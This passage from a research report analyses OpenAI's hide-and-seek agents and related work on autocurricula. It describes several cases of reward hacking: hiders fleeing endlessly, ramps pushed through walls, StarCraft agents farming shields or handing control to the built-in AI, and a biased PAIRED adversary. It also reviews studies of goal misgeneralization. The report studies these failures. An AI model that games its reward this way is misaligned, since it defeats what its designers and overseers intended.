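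Two works from 2026 have related names or settings but different aims. *AgentGarten* gives the game to pretrained agents, so it can't show whether learning from scratch would produce the stages. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) presents a simulator that runs up to 33 million steps a second with a single agent. It is designed for problems such as search and rescue, and it rewards searchers for exploring and for finding targets. At that speed, simulating the 91 billion steps that preceded box surfing would take less than an hour, excluding the time needed to train the network, but only in a far simpler world than OpenAI's.

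### Rewarding novelty instead of competition

Baker and colleagues tested whether agents with an incentive to explore would learn to use the same objects without opponents. They used intrinsic motivation, a family of methods that reward an agent for encountering something new. These experiments had no hiders or seekers, and no reward based on visibility.

Their simplest version counts visits. An agent that enters a state S receives

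0.1 / √N(S)

where N(S) is the number of visits so far. The first visit is worth 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01, so the agent gains by moving on. The researchers also started all agents and objects in one quarter of the arena, to make sure that there was somewhere new to go.

The result then depends on what counts as a state. When the state consisted only of the boxes' positions, a single agent learned to move around and moved the boxes a great deal. Adding the boxes' rotation and velocity substantially reduced movement. Movement was also low with one to three agents when the state included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, and box movement fell the most.

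A likely reason is the number of states. The method sorts each measurement into 30 bins, so two coordinates give 900 combinations, and an agent has to push the box somewhere else to reach a new one. Five measurements give 24.3 million combinations, so small nudges and turns are enough to reach new ones. If the agent's own position is also counted, it can reach new combinations by moving around without touching the boxes.

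The researchers also tried random network distillation, a method meant for observations with many dimensions. One network has fixed random parameters, and a second learns to predict the first one's output for the states the agent visits. The reward is the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar. With full observations, the method did slightly better than counting visits.

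Baker and colleagues conclude that counting visits requires somebody to pick out the interesting measurements by hand, whereas competition doesn't need as much supervision. The first claim is well supported, but the second needs some qualification because people also guided hide-and-seek. Its designers chose a game in which blocking a line of sight helps the hiders, gave the hiders time to prepare, supplied locks, and varied the walls. They didn't have to specify that a ramp beside a fort was an interesting arrangement, since the seekers discovered this because there were hiders inside the fort.

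The measure used in the comparison is also limited, because distance moved is a rough stand-in for meaningful interaction. An agent that keeps pushing a box in circles scores higher than a hider that makes good use of a box by locking it in place. The researchers judged the quality of the behaviour by watching it. OpenAI describes the novelty-seeking agents as moving objects around "in a seemingly undirected fashion". Tests of the two kinds of agents on other tasks gave more mixed results, described in the section on goals and habits.

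### A bounded game

Hide-and-seek in its current form probably has no seventh stage. Baker and colleagues also think one unlikely, and call the game's strategy space "inherently bounded." Once the hiders have locked every loose object and shut themselves in, the seekers have nothing left to use, and the hiders can only improve by doing this faster. Most people once thought locked ramps were the final stage too, so this prediction calls for some caution. The researchers' larger hope, that competition could lead to open-ended growth in complexity, depends on richer environments than this one.

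The researchers' variations on the game show how much the rules influence what agents build. In one version, hiders could also earn reward by eating food in the middle of the arena while every hider was out of sight. They learned to build their fort around the food, and the game went through the same first four stages. Food consumption fell as seekers got better at chasing, rose once the hiders had forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps.

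In another version, the food vanished when a hider reached it, and new food appeared elsewhere in a central square. To eat safely, the hiders needed a fort around the whole square. They learned to build one after about 15 billion steps when the square's side was a sixth of the arena's, and after 45 billion when it was a fifth. When it was a quarter, they gave up on the food and built a small fort for themselves. The larger fort would have brought more reward, but training converged on the smaller one. Agents may therefore never find a better strategy that the game allows, and adding objectives won't necessarily lengthen the sequence of strategies.

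### Attempts to go further

Later researchers have mostly tried to keep producing new tasks by adding a component that generates or selects them. The work described here produced harder levels, new tactics and better win rates, but most of it didn't measure chains of strategies and counter-strategies, and none of it demonstrated one longer than the six in hide-and-seek.

MAESTRO, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, chooses the opponent and the level together in two-player games, because a maze that is easy against one opponent can be very difficult against another. It keeps a set of past opponents and, for each one, a store of levels on which the learner had high regret, meaning a large estimated gap between its actual result and its best possible one. As training went on, the chosen levels had denser walls in a laser-tag game and more sharp turns in a racing game. The tasks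 got harder, but a track with more turns is harder in the same way as the previous one and may not require a new kind of strategy.

In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) made the task generator a learner too. Four defenders move sideways along one end of a ten-lane board. At the other end, the task generator plays an attacker that creates enemy units and chooses their lane, health, speed, damage and other traits. Stronger units take more energy to create. The units then advance by fixed rules, and the attacker wins if one gets across the board or a defender dies. Hill trained both sides for 500 episodes, repeated this 100 times, and counted four tactics he had defined in advance.

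After training, the attacker threatened both flanks at once in 94 per cent of episodes and sent one unit directly behind another in 98 per cent. The defenders spread out over different lanes in 93 per cent and massed in one lane in 81 per cent. When both sides acted at random, none of these rates exceeded 11 per cent. Hill then trained each side against an opponent that acted at random and never learned, and the rates fell to between 9 and 21 per cent. Differences in average game length, which ranged from 14 to 216 steps, don't explain the drop. Per step, the attacker still used its tactics about four times as often when it had trained against learning defenders, and the defenders used theirs at least fifty times as often when they had trained against a learning attacker.

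This is good evidence that each side's learning shaped the other's, but the tactics are loosely defined. A "tandem" attack is supposed to put a sturdy unit in front of a dangerous one, but the count includes any two units that appear in the same lane one step apart, whatever their traits. "Spreading" means only that no two defenders share a lane for five steps. Four defenders placed at random in ten lanes would all be in different lanes about half the time at any given moment, so the random players' rate of under 1 per cent is probably due in large part to where they start.

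The result also doesn't show a longer sequence. Hill describes a cycle in which defenders respond to flanking by spreading out, attackers respond by attacking in tandem, and defenders then mass together, which presumably makes flanking attractive again. This resembles the looping version of the invented payoff table in the previous section more than the six stages. The evidence even for this cycle is thin, because the published curve of rising and falling survival times illustrates the idea and doesn't plot data from a single run. Hill thinks longer training would probably reveal more elaborate strategies, but his 500 episodes on a laptop don't show whether it would.

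*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a program that takes in video and text and produces text, to choose tasks for agents that control small armies in StarCraft battles. After the agents have trained on one battle for 10 million steps, the model receives a video of their play, their win rate and a list of the tasks so far, and recommends what they should train on next. The video is meant to show progress that the win rate misses. In one case the agents had a win rate of zero, but they had gained a clear advantage in numbers before losing to the last enemy unit. The model kept them on the same task, and their win rate rose to about 80 per cent.

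Each curriculum consisted of 16 tasks. The researchers then trained the agents for another 10 million steps on each of three battles that no curriculum had included, and repeated everything with five random seeds. With three Stalkers against four Zealots, agents from the video-guided curriculum won 84 per cent of their games, while agents from a random curriculum, or from one chosen by the same model from text alone, won none. With three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, agents won 76 per cent with the video-guided curriculum, 59 per cent with the random one and 21 per cent with the text-only one. With ten marines against eleven, agents from all three curricula won close to 50 per cent.

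The video clearly helped in two of the three battles, but the method selects tasks from a fixed list, and the enemy in every battle is the game's built-in AI, which doesn't learn. That isn't an autocurriculum by the definition in this report's opening sentence, although Pantè and colleagues use the word. The method was also outperformed on two of the three unseen battles by agents that trained from scratch with the best settings for each battle. Those settings came from an earlier search of about 1,700 combinations, which used roughly a hundred times as many steps as the whole video-guided curriculum.

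## Unplanned solutions: running away, riding boxes and trapping opponents

Box surfing was one of several solutions that nobody at OpenAI had planned. Hiders also learned to flee across open ground behind a carried wall, and to push ramps out of the arena altogether. In a related game about food, they shut the seekers in a corner before the seekers could move. In every one of these cases the agents earned their reward as the rules defined it. The cases differ in what made them possible:

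| What made it possible | What the agents did | What earned the reward | What the designers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in the reward or boundary rules | Hiders ran away for ever behind a carried wall | Keeping every hider out of sight | A contest in one place |
| An error of the physics simulator | Hiders pushed ramps through the arena wall | Keeping every hider out of sight | Walls that hold objects in |
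| A permitted action with an unforeseen use | Seekers rode boxes to the shelter | Seeing any hider | No way in once hiders had locked the ramps |
| A way of disabling the opponent | Hiders boxed the seekers into a corner | Keeping seekers from the food | A large fort around the food |

### Running away for ever

In the first versions of hide-and-seek, the ground had no edge. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall, then ran backwards with it indefinitely while the seekers chased them without seeing them. The story comes from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about learning systems that found solutions their makers hadn't expected. The paper is a sequel to a 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and others of similar stories, mostly from simulated evolution, such as a six-legged robot that turned upside down and moved without putting its feet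 on the ground.

Each part of this odd manoeuvre follows from the rules. The published rules limit an agent's sight by angle and by obstacles but give no maximum range, so a hider on an open plain needs something to stand behind, however far it has run. Agents can grab only what is in front of them, so a hider that keeps a wall between itself and its pursuers has to face them and move backwards. If both teams run equally fast, seekers who start late never catch up or get round the side.

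Accounts of this episode differ slightly. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders would always win. The technology site Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, reports that they ran off with a box, and only "in rare cases". The object is probably the same, since some of the boxes are long enough to pass for walls. The claims about frequency can both be true if hiders in the unbounded game seldom learned to run away endlessly but always won once they had.

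To stop agents from running away, OpenAI added outer walls and a penalty for leaving. Dharna and colleagues describe a penalty that depends on how far outside an agent goes, whereas *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* gives a flat −10. The flat penalty is much larger than the reward for staying hidden, so agents no longer gain by fleeing. However, they still used a carried shield in some of the versions without walls.

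The hiders that ran away were hidden, so the reward measured hiding correctly, but the rules didn't limit where they could hide. Children playing hide-and-seek know without being told that the next town is out of bounds, but the agents could learn such a limit only from a penalty.

### Pushing ramps through walls

In another case the fault was in MuJoCo, the physics engine that computes how bodies in the arena move and collide. Dharna and colleagues explain that hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, and it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI attributed this to contact physics, the engine's handling of bodies that touch. Such engines advance the simulation in small time steps and generally let bodies overlap slightly before forcing them apart. An object pressed hard into a corner can then come out on the wrong side, which is probably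 how the ramps got through the wall.

Pushing ramps out of the arena is a better defence than locking them, because seekers can then use them neither to get into a fort nor to get on to a box. Hiders who had pushed both ramps out would have prevented the fifth stage, in which seekers ride boxes, before it began. The published statistics on moved and locked ramps don't show how often this happened.

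According to Packt Hub, seekers also learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This behavior is harder to classify, because Packt Hub's one-line description is too brief to show what caused the launch. Any slope turns some forward speed into upward speed, so a strong runner may be able to launch itself under correct physics. The launch may equally depend on a faulty collision between agent, ramp and wall.

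### How surfing works

Surfing combines two ordinary actions, moving and grabbing. An agent moves by applying a horizontal force to its own body, which works even when the body isn't touching the ground. It grabs an object by switching on a weld, a constraint that fixes the object's position and angle relative to the agent. The game allows the weld if the object is near enough, even if the agent is standing on top of it.

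So when a seeker on top of a box grabs it and pushes itself towards the shelter, the weld takes the box along. If F is the force on the agent, the two of them accelerate together at

a = (F − friction) / (mass of agent + mass of box)

which is positive as long as F is greater than the friction between box and floor. The agent's height above the floor doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

A person standing on a box can't travel like this. To push herself forwards, she has to push backwards on the box with her feet. Since she is also holding on to the box, the net force on the two together is zero, and they stay where they are, apart from any movement she gains by hopping and jerking. The force that moves the seeker has no opposite force on the box, so the seeker can ride the box across a room, as a person could with a small jet engine strapped to her back.

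The hiders' reply works because a locked box stays put, however hard a seeker on top of it pushes.

Dharna and colleagues say that the seekers exploited a bug in the physics simulator. They quote OpenAI's explanation that surfing is possible because of the agents' "actuation mechanism", but insert "in MuJoCo" in brackets, which wrongly attributes the mechanism to the simulator. OpenAI chose the movement action when it built its game on top of MuJoCo, and MuJoCo correctly computed how a body welded to a box moves under a horizontal force. A ramp going through a wall, by contrast, is an error in the physics engine.

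Baker and colleagues describe surfing more accurately, tracing it to the movement action. In their list of exploits the agents found, they put it under small inaccuracies in the design of the environment and list inaccuracies in the physics simulation separately. OpenAI wasn't consistent about this in public. In its tweet announcing the result, which the news site The Sociable reproduced, it said that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics".

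Surfing is a "bug" in the loose sense that a real body of this kind couldn't do it and the designers hadn't meant to allow it. But calling it a bug could lead readers to blame MuJoCo and expect a better engine to remove it, when the same movement rule would allow surfing even in a perfect engine.

### Trapping the seekers

The food games described in the previous section added food to the hide-and-seek reward. Baker and colleagues also tried a game that rewarded agents only for food.

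The arena contained only its outer walls, seven long boxes, and fifty food pellets scattered at random over a central square two-thirds the size of the arena. Two seekers tried to collect the pellets and three hiders tried to stop them. Each time a seeker collected a pellet, every seeker received +3, every hider received −3, and the pellet was permanently removed. Each seeker could therefore earn at most 150, and each hider at most zero.

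A game lasted 200 steps. Only the hiders could move during the first 100, and they couldn't move during the last 60. Both teams were therefore active for only 40 steps, and whatever the hiders built had to keep working after they stopped moving. After the first 100 steps, the hiders received a penalty of −1 when they were too close to the arena wall, which was meant to keep them in the region with the food.

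The researchers hoped that this more direct competition would get the hiders to build large, complex forts covering as much of the food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders had learned to find the seekers during the preparation phase, push them into a corner, and wall them in with boxes. The rule for that phase stopped the seekers from acting, but evidently the hiders could still move them like any other object.

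Two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were there, the third hider quickly fetched a box and began to close the trap, leaving the other two a way out. The hiders also learned to use two long boxes so that the seekers couldn't escape. Baker and colleagues call the strategy extremely efficient and effective, and emphasise that it came as a complete surprise.

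Geometry makes trapping the seekers less surprising. If "two-thirds" refers to the side of the square, as the fractions in the other food games do, the perimeter of the food area is 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7, times the width of the arena. Each of the seven boxes would have to span 38 per cent of that width to enclose the area. In the game with moving food, hiders with eight long boxes had failed to learn to enclose a central square only a quarter as wide as the arena. The hiders could perhaps have protected part of the food, but a full enclosure was far beyond anything training had produced. A trap only needs to be big enough for two seekers, and the corner of the arena already provides two of its sides. If the trap holds, the seekers collect no food, the same result as with a perfect fort.

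The researchers then varied the wall penalty:

| Penalty for hiders near the wall | Samples before trapping emerged | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stays inside the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | All the hiders get out before the trap closes |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | Hiders stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box |

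Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed, and none of them led to a fort around the food. It is fairly clear why training took longer. Without a penalty, a hider caught behind the boxes loses nothing. When the penalty starts after preparation, the hiders have to time the last box so that they can get out of the corner. When it applies throughout, they lose reward by going near the corner, so they need a tool to reach it. The penalty made trapping more elaborate and harder to learn, but trapping still earned more reward than anything else the hiders had found.

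### Specification gaming or good play?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning the reward as written without doing what the designers wanted. The agents in all these cases earned the reward as written, so whether they were gaming it depends on what OpenAI wanted, which was several things at once.

If the aim was simply for the agents to be good at their games, then their unplanned solutions were ordinary good play, not gaming. In CoastRunners, by contrast, an agent scored well without succeeding at the game. Dharna and colleagues recount how OpenAI trained an agent on this boat-racing game, which also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, while crashing into other boats and never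 finishing the race. In hide-and-seek, the agents' solutions did achieve the object of the game, since seekers who surf on boxes find the hiders and hiders who run off behind a wall are out of sight.

People usually welcome unexpected moves in a game with settled rules. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which broke a convention Go players learn as children, and some people watching thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and players now study it. AlphaGo wasn't gaming its task, because the task was only to win at Go and the rules define what counts as winning.

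The programmers didn't care who won at hide-and-seek, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. They wanted to observe how competition would drive the agents to find and use tools. Baker and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept that such competition can lead to "physically grounded and human-relevant behavior". The score was a means of producing that behavior, so an agent could win by the rules without doing what the researchers wanted to see.

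Given this purpose, endless flight is a clear case of specification gaming. It involves a tool of sorts, but once hiders can't lose, competition no longer drives the agents to learn new skills. Pushing ramps through walls also fails to serve the purpose, because it relies on a simulator error with no real-world equivalent.

Surfing kept the competition going and led the hiders to a new defence, which is what the researchers wanted to see. But a robot would need a jet engine to do it, so it isn't physically grounded in any useful sense. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth of their six stages and also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent.

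The trap has the best claim to be good play, since it takes tools and teamwork, and real bodies could do the same. The researchers designed this game to produce large forts because they wanted an example of complex behaviour arising from competition. The trap is such an example, though not the one they predicted. A strict reader may object that the game produced no forts, which meets the definition of specification gaming to the letter. But much of the talk about agents "breaking" hide-and-seek confuses being surprised by a solution with being badly served by it.

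Dharna and colleagues instead separate flaws in the objective from weaknesses in the environment. They put hide-and-seek in the second category, where the objective may be good but the agents reach it by unintended means. That description fits surfing. They concede that endless flight could belong in either category, but count it as a weakness in the environment because OpenAI fixed it by changing the arena as well as the reward. This is an odd basis for a classification, since the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the objective if OpenAI had fixed it with the penalty alone.

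The odd rule does address a real difficulty, however. Hiders can win by running away only if the arena has no boundary and the reward doesn't require them to stay in one place. Designers who check the reward and the arena separately can find no fault in either and miss the problem.

### Why learning opponents find loopholes

An opponent's learning can make a loophole worth using even when the loophole hasn't changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seeker gets into a fort in 60 per cent of its attempts with a free ramp and 20 per cent with clumsy surfing. Training will then favour the ramp, and any slight tendency to surf will probably fade. Once the hiders lock the ramps far away, the ramp's success rate drops to zero. Surfing still works 20 per cent of the time, so it is now the best option available, and training can start to improve it.

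Opponents also create situations that designers haven't tested. In OpenAI's game, the hiders moved ramps to the edge of the arena, locked them and left loose boxes nearby, only because the seekers had learned to use ramps. A designer trying out the game by hand would have had little reason to check what an agent could do in that arrangement.

The number of games played also matters. A useful accident that happens once in ten million games would happen about 38 times in the 380 million games that preceded surfing. But a lone learner that plays as many games has the same advantage, and the CoastRunners agent found its lagoon without any learning opponent. Baker and colleagues didn't count exploits with and without an opponent, so the case for a special effect of competition rests on the argument above and on when surfing appeared. Dharna and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is commonplace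 in modern AI. They may well be right, but their 26 anecdotes can't show how common it is, because they chose them for being surprising.

Competition can also close a loophole. When the seekers learned to surf, the hiders learned to lock the boxes, and the designers didn't have to do anything. In a task without opponents, an exploit normally stays until somebody changes the task. Opponents can counter an exploit only if the game gives them a way to. The seekers could never catch up with hiders who ran off behind a wall, so OpenAI had to intervene.

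When designers fix an exploit, the agents face a new challenge, much as they do when an opponent changes strategy. The policy that now earns the most reward may be the one the designers intended, or it may be another unplanned one, such as using a long box to push seekers into a corner. Unlike in an autocurriculum, a person has set the new task. This qualifies the claim that the hide-and-seek agents generated their own curriculum, because all six stages come from a game whose boundaries OpenAI had already adjusted after watching hiders run away.

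### StarCraft armies and a biased trainer

Two exploits in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge raise the same questions about repairs. The challenge is a set of small battles in which each unit of an army is a separate learning agent. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields, but enemy units of the Protoss race regenerate their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to repeatedly attack these units and let them recover, when they could have killed them.

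In an invented example, a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Destroying it at once earns 150 points for damage. If the agents instead strip the shield four times, letting it regenerate in between, and then kill the unit, they earn 100 + 4 × 50 = 300. The score doubles, although the enemy has still lost only one unit. This is specification gaming by any definition, since the designers had introduced the rewards for damage to help the agents learn to win battles.

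In the other exploit, the agents learned to run off the edge of the battlefield and let StarCraft's built-in AI fight for them. The training program controlled them only within a certain area, and beyond it the built-in AI, a fairly competent player, took over. Their reward went up, and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at the behaviour. They then changed the boundary so that the built-in AI couldn't intervene.

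Dharna and colleagues say the escapes happened after the designers had fixed the shield problem. But the account they print from Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, places the escapes in the first experiments, which had no reward shaping (extra rewards for intermediate achievements such as damage). The escapes may therefore have come first, which makes them weak evidence that one repair led to the next exploit. They better support the conclusion that a simpler reward isn't enough to keep loopholes out.

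In both StarCraft cases the loophole was there from the start, waiting for an agent to come across it. PAIRED, a training method from 2020, had one that may have come into being only as the agents learned. PAIRED is supposed to produce tasks at the right level of difficulty, and it uses three learners. One is the protagonist, the agent that the researchers want to train. A second agent, the antagonist, attempts the same tasks. The third learner is an adversary that sets them. The adversary and the antagonist both earn

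antagonist's return − protagonist's return

and the protagonist earns more as this difference shrinks. The idea is that a task which the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't must be possible, and must contain something for the protagonist to learn.

That reasoning holds only if both agents face the same task. The researchers tried the method on a simulated robot, with an adversary that could change the resistance of a joint during an episode, and training failed. According to Dharna and colleagues, the adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart, making the task easy for the antagonist and applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist. For example, if the antagonist would score 80 and the protagonist 60 under equal treatment, the difference is 20. If the adversary helps the antagonist reach 100 and holds the protagonist to 10, the difference is 90. The adversary and the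 antagonist then earn far more reward, and the protagonist gets tasks from which it can learn almost nothing.

The researchers never fully established how the adversary recognised the agents. The protagonist and the antagonist may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which of them was controlling it. The antagonist might also have learned to return to positions that identified it. If so, the loophole arose during training, because two untrained agents behave much alike, and inspecting the method beforehand would not have revealed it.

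## Did the agents learn the goal or only habits that earned reward?

Hiders earned the same reward whether they ran behind a wall or shut themselves in a fort. Saying that they wanted to stay hidden in both cases could mean that training kept selecting for the original reward, that the agents' behaviour kept earning it, or, most strongly, that the agents had some representation of being hidden and acted to bring it about.

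The claim about training is true almost by definition, since the scoring rule never changed. The claim about behaviour is also well supported, as long as "earning" means doing better than the alternatives against the opponents the agents faced at the time.

High reward in training doesn't show whether a hider has learned the goal or only habits that earned reward. One hider might learn to push boxes into gaps, lock them, and lock any ramp it comes across. Another might work out where seekers could see it from and do whatever prevents that. If the two act alike in every training game, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't select for one over the other.

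*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this argument. Suppose an intended and an unintended goal have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal does very badly on the intended one. An agent that pursues the unintended goal optimally everywhere is then also optimal for the intended goal in training, so a method that guarantees only optimal behaviour in training may produce this agent. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how likely it is.

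The hiders' inputs also make the claim about their aims harder to assess. The published list of inputs includes the time left in the preparation phase, but not the reward or any signal that a seeker has spotted a hider. A hider in a sealed room therefore has to infer whether it is hidden.

### Changed games and new tasks

Baker and colleagues tested trained agents, without further training, in games outside the range they had trained on. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were four to six hiders instead of at most three, or three or four ramps instead of two. Extra boxes barely lowered it.

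The average reward would decline somewhat even if each hider hid as well as before, because the whole team loses its reward if even one hider is visible. Suppose, for illustration, that each hider independently stays out of sight 95 per cent of the time. A team of three would then be fully hidden in 86 per cent of steps and a team of six in 74 per cent, so the average reward per scored step would drop from 0.71 to 0.47.

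The agents evidently hadn't just memorised a routine for two ramps. But a rule such as "lock every ramp within reach" would work as well on a third ramp as understanding what ramps are for. The network processes all objects of one kind with the same parameters, which makes such rules easy to extend. In all these games, a closed shelter still hid whoever was inside, so we can't tell from the results whether the hiders sought concealment or just closed shelters.

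The researchers also gave single agents five new tasks. They compared networks first trained on hide-and-seek with networks first trained to seek novelty and networks with no useful training.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty-seeking |
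| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it, and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, with slightly slower learning |

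Agents that had built forts in millions of games had no head start in Shelter Construction, the task where one would most expect them to benefit. The simulation sends 100 rays from the walls towards a cylinder, and the agent loses 0.001 points at each step for every ray that gets through. An agent that left the cylinder fully exposed for all 150 steps would lose 15 points. A box that stops a ray would also block a seeker's view, so the task has nearly the same geometry as building a fort.

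OpenAI concluded that the agents had a latent skill at building shelters but couldn't use it in other contexts after a little retraining. It suspected that the network stores its skills in an entangled way that makes them hard to adapt. That is a reasonable reading, but the test is better evidence about the agents' skills than about their aims, because a hider that sought its own concealment would have no reason to shelter a cylinder. The researchers had also replaced the network's final layer with random values before retraining, which may have erased part of what the agents had learned about building.

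Baker and colleagues saved policies from each of the six stages and retrained them on the same tasks. In the two construction tasks, policies from the first stage, before any hider had built anything, did about as well as later ones. Hundreds of millions of games of fort building had apparently taught the agents nothing that helped them build something else. In Lock and Return, performance rose with every stage, and policies from the sixth did 20 per cent better than those from the first.

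Object Counting showed the opposite pattern. The researchers froze the policy and trained only a small classifier to read its memory. First-stage policies did much better than all later ones and better than the networks without hide-and-seek training. Perhaps agents need to keep track of what has gone behind walls when they run and chase, but not when they sit in forts. Whatever the reason, the agents kept this ability only while it was useful or until something else overwrote it.

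The food games described earlier changed the reward. When the food stayed in one place, the hiders built their forts around it. Each of the five pellets could earn them +1 per step, for a total of up to five times the reward for hiding. When the food moved over too large an area, they ignored it. These agents appear to have learned from scratch under the new reward, so the experiments show what behavior each reward produces under this kind of training, but not what goal a trained hider pursues. To find that out, researchers have to put a trained hider in a new situation without retraining it.

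### When a learned goal parts from the reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of this kind on single agents. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. In the best-known experiment, an agent was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which it jumps over obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

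The agent had trained on many different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. The variety that mattered was in the coin's position. OpenAI's hide-and-seek varied its walls and boxes at random, but every box blocked both a seeker's movement and its view, so shutting seekers out and staying out of sight went together in game after game.

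In another test, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it earned reward only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It seemed to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, when they had been only a means to reward. Fort building could have become a goal for the hiders in the same way.

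Langosco and colleagues separately examined the value network of the CoinRun agent, which learned by PPO, the algorithm used in hide-and-seek. The network's forecast of reward was highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall permeable. The agent would have stopped at the wall if its policy had been seeking the highest forecast, but it went straight through in all 114 cases because the policy had learned to go right.

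A policy doesn't automatically adopt the goal implicit in the forecasts used to train it. The hide-and-seek value network received the full state and may well have learned to recognise concealment, but the policy it trained could still have learned something cruder.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a measure of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing a goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule that optimises nothing. In a small gridworld, one agent kept going to the old location of a goal, and its path was about eight million times as probable if it was pursuing a goal. The fixed rule better explained the path of an agent that got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point. The measure needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. The researchers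 add that it doesn't naturally fit systems of several agents, so it can't simply be applied to hide-and-seek.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition. A goal is consistent with an agent's behaviour if the agent performs the corresponding task well without further tuning, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires it. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, the agent must also have been able to learn the intended task quickly. Otherwise, the failure counts as a lack of ability.

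One of their cases shows that it may matter little whether an agent can perceive its reward. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert guide that did so. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though its observations included its past reward. It had learned to follow the guide, which had always been enough to earn reward during training.

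An agent's own actions can also make its habits outdated. In a gridworld, agents collect apples while monsters chase them, and a shield destroys a monster on contact. One agent trained only on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps didn't make this mistake, because it had already experienced a world without monsters. Hide-and-seek agents also change each other's circumstances, so a habit that made sense against one set of opponents may persist after those opponents have changed.

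*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how the choice of training situations affects the goal an agent learns. It compares training for the best average result with training to minimise the largest regret, or shortfall from the best possible result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour in 1 per cent of training levels, and that an agent pursuing the substitute loses one point in each of those levels. The average loss is only 0.01 points, which approximate training may overlook, but the largest regret is a full point. The paper proves that approximate training for the average can produce misgeneralization, while approximate training for the smallest worst-case regret cannot.

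In its experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn gridworlds did misgeneralize. Agents trained on levels selected by regret were more robust, though they didn't always learn the policy that the theory calls for. OpenAI also drew its layouts at random. But a different method of choosing levels could have helped to separate closed shelters from concealment only if some of the available levels separated the two.

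In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what happens when an agent trains on one goal and then another. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then put each agent into mazes containing two objects, where nothing in training had determined which one it should choose. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 games per pair.

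The choices turned out to be fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so that a lead of 2 points means a preference of about 88 per cent. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the object that the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of those pairs, where guessing would give 50.

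After the second stage of training, agents still had some preference for features they had learned to pursue in the first, even if the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about the second target's new features. The agents favoured shape over colour. In one of the earlier maze tests by Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. It is hard to predict which feature of a goal a network will learn to pursue.

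An autocurriculum also trains agents in successive stages, so a hider's early preference for closed rooms could persist similarly. The parallel is loose, because Brown and Young changed the rewarded object, while hide-and-seek changed only the opponents. The order of Brown and Young's two stages also seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since a model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the researchers' own model.

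### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

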